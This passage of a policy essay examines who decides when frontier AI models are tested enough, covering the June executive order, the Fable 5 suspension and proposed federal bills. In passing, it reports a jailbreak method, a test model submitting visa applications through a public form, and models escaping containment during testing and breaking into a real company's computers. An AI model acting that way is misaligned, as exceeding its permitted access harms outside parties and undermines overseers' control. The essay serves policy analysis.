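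Polio allows a rougher but more direct comparison of the two kinds of harm. Langmuir and colleagues report preliminary rates of paralytic polio in New York State, outside New York City, from May to October 1955 of 4.0 per 100,000 among vaccinated children aged 6 to 10 and 20.9 among the unvaccinated. If the groups were otherwise similar, vaccinating a million such children prevented about 169 paralytic cases that season. The Cutter vaccine was linked to 158 paralytic cases. By this estimate, withholding a safe polio vaccine from about 935,000 children for the season would have caused as much paralysis as the Cutter vaccine did.

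The groups may have differed in other ways, and New York's rates may not apply elsewhere. But the comparison shows why abandoning the vaccine after Cutter would have been a serious mistake. It does not justify the government's decision to license the vaccine in a day. Polio was most common in summer, so spending two more weeks in April checking the manufacturers' discarded lots would have reduced protection only slightly and could have prevented most of the harm. The failure also caused delays later, because vaccination rates fell as people lost trust.

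How much harm a delay does therefore depends on when people need the product. If attackers are six months from having a model like Heron, two more weeks of testing would use up less than a tenth of the defenders' head start. If attackers already have one, the same two weeks could leave hospitals and power companies exposed, and the regulator would have a stronger reason to let a few defenders start while the tests continue.

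## Who decides today when a model has been tested enough?

In the United States the developer decides, because releasing a model needs no federal approval. The federal government can ask for early access or a delay, and in June 2026 it showed it could also force a model off the market within hours. The European Commission has had stronger formal powers since August, but it's unclear how far they cover models that are still in testing.

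### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

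Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Officials can also help choose the trusted partners.

A high score brings a model into the scheme, but no score counts as a pass or a fail. The order also sets no standard that a model's safeguards must meet. Because the benchmark covers only hacking, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might never come under the scheme. The NSA director must consult several officials about each designation, but the head of NIST, which houses CAISI, is not one of them. NIST only advises on the scheme's design.

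The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order adds no money and that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

According to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the agencies finished the framework by the August deadline and began discussing next steps. Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense, but the government could still say what level of ability concerns it and what a developer should do about a high score.

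For Heron, the delay from taking part would depend on when the 30 days began. If the government got access on day 121, along with the other outside testers, its review would end on day 151, only two days after partners were due to start. But the government would spend the first 14 days testing versions that were still changing. If it waited for the finished model on day 135, partners could not start until day 165.

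The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials therefore cannot use that section to create a licence, but the order does not stop them from restricting a model under another law. They did so ten days after Trump signed it.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's account of the suspension. Before Fable 5 went on sale in June, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who work for Anthropic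 or live in the United States.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used its export control powers, which normally keep sensitive technology from going abroad but can also restrict foreigners' access to it inside the country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

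The government said it feared that hostile actors could get past the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. As the company understood it, someone had asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model found a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

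Sexton reports that another company found the jailbreak and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier evaluations. The Wall Street Journal traced the order to talks between US officials and the chief executive of Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and is a partner in Project Glasswing.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes how the government restored access in two steps. In late June, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

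Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release, and would assign research teams to work on the government's concerns. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says Fable came back with tighter safeguards that sent more requests to weaker models.

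The directive showed that the government can act quickly, but it was poorly targeted. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak if Anthropic had been able to keep serving American customers. The order also locked out foreign employees who might have helped fix the problem. Since the government published no evidence, the public has only Anthropic's word that the jailbreak was minor, and the company had a strong commercial reason to play it down.

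Cato calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise". It objects that outsiders don't know what made Fable too dangerous on 12 June or safe enough on 30 June, and that Anthropic could get the decision reversed only through private talks. Cato also dislikes formal licensing, but argues that an agency empowered by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons and hear appeals.

That is a strong criticism, but Cato's conclusion that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation goes beyond the evidence, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable. The case shows that taking part did not protect the company, which weakens the incentive to join a voluntary scheme.

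Sexton asks whether the government would have treated OpenAI the same way, given that GPT-5.5 had similar abilities. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Without published criteria, the government cannot easily show that the June order wasn't political, though the earlier dispute does not prove that it was.

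### Compulsory reports without a penalty

In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers they must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. In *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, Aydogan (2026) reports that the task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

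The announcement came after Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the incident prompted the task force's first action. Officials learned of the August applications only in October, so a firm reporting deadline could be useful even for incidents that hurt nobody.

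The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and began work on a 120-day timetable (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, notes that the task force does not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which the June order had made an adviser on which models to designate.

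In November the task force discussed how to get critical industries to report attacks carried out with AI. In *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, Constantin (2026) notes that the US law on sharing information about cyberattacks was due to expire in December. Reports from victims would be a useful check on developers, who may not notice when their models break into someone else's computers.

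### Britain waits its turn

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It relies on the goodwill of developers, nearly all of them American. In September, a request from the White House conflicted with that goodwill.

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026),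 in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI.

The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not always led developers to keep British testers out before launch, since UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before June.

The restriction lasted 17 days after it became public. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed it, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work.

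Protecting American systems first is a reasonable reason not to give a powerful model to foreign companies, but a weaker reason to exclude a small team of testers who never receive the weights. A second team can also catch faults the first one misses.

Testing in sequence would take longer too. If Heron's American review ran from day 121 to day 151 and UK AISI could only start its own 28-day review afterwards, the British results would arrive on day 179, 30 days later than if both reviews had started together. A developer that did not want to wait would release the model without those results.

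Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest the institute depend less on early access. For example, it could set requirements for British companies that test AI for critical infrastructure, and build on Inspect, its free testing software, which several other countries' institutes already use. This would preserve some of its influence if access ended again, but British officials would still learn about a dangerous new model later than they do now.

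### State laws

California's SB 53 is already in force. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June proposal for federal law, says that California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework and a system card for each frontier model. The framework describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

These laws make it easier for outsiders to see what a company has promised, but the company still decides what to promise. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the state laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate. If Heron's developer promised only a week of testing and then tested for a week, it would have kept its promise, and under SB 53 it would not need anyone's approval to release the model.

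### Europe's powers

The Next Web reported in August that the EU's AI Act now lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

The first serious test of these powers may concern models that escaped before release. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

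Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over this conduct because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption fits OpenAI's research prototype best, since the company never intended to release it. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test when the model broke into a real company's computers. The developers could reply that they meant to run a simulation and that the model's escape was an accident.

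If the lawyers are right, the European Commission's powers start too late to deal with much of the danger described earlier. The Commission could act against a model once it was on sale, but only ordinary laws on hacking and damage would cover accidents during testing.

### Proposals for Congress

Companies, campaigners and members of Congress have all proposed federal rules. OpenAI released *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on the day Trump signed his order. The paper would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the release. The developer would make the final decision and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

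Anthropic's proposal followed eight days later, two days before the government suspended Fable. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. An independent evaluator would review the developer's tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or deter a dangerous release, with fines that rise for repeat offences.

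Amodei, in an essay also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares this to the regulation of aircraft and wants the government to be able to prevent or reverse a release. To limit abuse, the government could act only on the four listed dangers, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated its support for a power to block models in its statement of 12 June, provided the process was fair, transparent and set out in law.

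Sexton's proposal for Third Way would also keep a model off the market if it failed a mandatory review. ARI would have federal examiners check each large developer continuously, including its internal use of models, against minimum standards that the government sets. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

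Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. The 269-page draft would require frontier developers to publish information about their models and undergo audits by private firms known as independent verification organisations, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2026). On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, developed as part of the same framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

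Under the bill described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the largest developers would have to retain a licensed verifier with access to their unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A catastrophe here means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

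The table compares the main proposals with the order now in force.

| Scheme | Is testing mandatory? | Who can block release? | What happens when time runs out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Nobody, under the order itself | Government access ends after 30 days at most |
| OpenAI | Yes, by CAISI before public release | Nobody | The developer may release the model without penalty |
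| Anthropic | Yes, with an independent evaluator | The government | The published summary sets no deadline |
| Third Way | Yes, before public release | CAISI or a system of licensed auditors | Decisions to block or release have time limits |
| ARI | Yes, by federal examiners | The government | An emergency order lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and outside assessments, but no required test before release | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, unless renewed |

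A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. It would also require companies to build the technical means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). That requirement is useful under any of these schemes because an order to stop a model achieves little if the developer cannot find and stop every copy.

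### What would have happened to Fable?

OpenAI's plan would have guaranteed Fable a government evaluation but would not have let CAISI suspend the model after someone reported the jailbreak. Under ARI's plan, the government could have acted as quickly as it did, but it would have had to petition a court by 5:21 pm on Monday 15 June. The judges would have looked for substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately, the government would probably have lost.

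The FRONTIER Act would have given the government more time. The commerce secretary could have issued a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary finding, which would have covered the whole 18-day suspension. But the secretary would have had to state in the order its basis and what Anthropic must do to end it. Anthropic could have demanded a prompt hearing, where the secretary would have had to justify the order, and could then have gone to court.

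The bill would make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still avoid the process by giving another reason, such as an ordinary export concern. If Congress wants to prevent another order like the one in June, it should state which export powers officials can still use against a model already on sale.

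Sexton mainly objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. The emergency power is useful once somebody has noticed a hazard, but a mandatory test makes it more likely that somebody notices in time. Congress could both require a test before release and provide an emergency power that covers the model's whole life.

### When the tester runs late

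OpenAI's deadline protects developers from a slow regulator. Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that it does so by putting the public at risk, because a model could be released untested just when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

In the earlier staffing estimate, three developers releasing models at Anthropic's pace would have produced 15 releases in 216 days, and a single team that needed 28 days for each could have evaluated only seven. Under OpenAI's rule, the developers could have released the other eight without a completed evaluation. If every release had needed approval with no deadline, the backlog would have reached nearly seven months of work.

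Hiring more testers is the best solution, but the law still needs a rule for when they fall behind. That rule could rely partly on the quick automated tests. If they found no dangerous ability, the developer could release the model on the deadline. If they found one, release would be delayed once, by perhaps 30 days, after which the regulator would have to either allow it or block it with written reasons.

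The countdown to the deadline should start only when the testers have the right versions of the model and enough access to test them properly. Otherwise a developer could use up most of the time by giving testers a slow connection or a version that refuses every dangerous request. If the regulator caused the delay, the countdown should continue.

ARI and the FRONTIER Act are right to make emergency bans expire, because a ban that lasted until officials reviewed it could punish a company for months on weak evidence. Developers are usually free to continue, but ARI sensibly proposes that further development or deployment stop while the developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate.

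### Who should do the checking?

The proposals also differ on whether government staff or private firms should carry out the checks. Amodei would accept either. Sexton warns that private verifiers, which the developers would pay, could approve models without real scrutiny, while a government tester could be slow and open to pressure from the White House.

Khan argues on practical grounds for starting with the government. Private assessors are most useful when a regulator has too many companies to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers, and creating a new industry to check them could take longer than hiring government examiners. ARI proposes that the government do all the checks at first, then share them with a verifier that each developer chooses. Later, each developer would have two verifiers, one it chose and one the government assigned, and federal examiners would keep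 a share of the work.

Starting with government testers seems better than starting with private firms, but government testers alone would not prevent another Fable case. The tester's findings need to be separate from the decision to block a model, and a court should be able to review both. Private verifiers alone would not provide this protection, because under the FRONTIER Act a cabinet member would still make the final decision.

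Federal law could also weaken existing rules. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and its summary cites California's SB 53 as an example of the kind of law it targets. OpenAI supports a single national standard. Anthropic supports overriding state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state rules years before CAISI has the tests and staff to replace them. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement is working. Ending the state requirements on a fixed date would be riskier, because nobody knows how long it will take to develop reliable tests for loss of control.

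The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it the day it was introduced. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.
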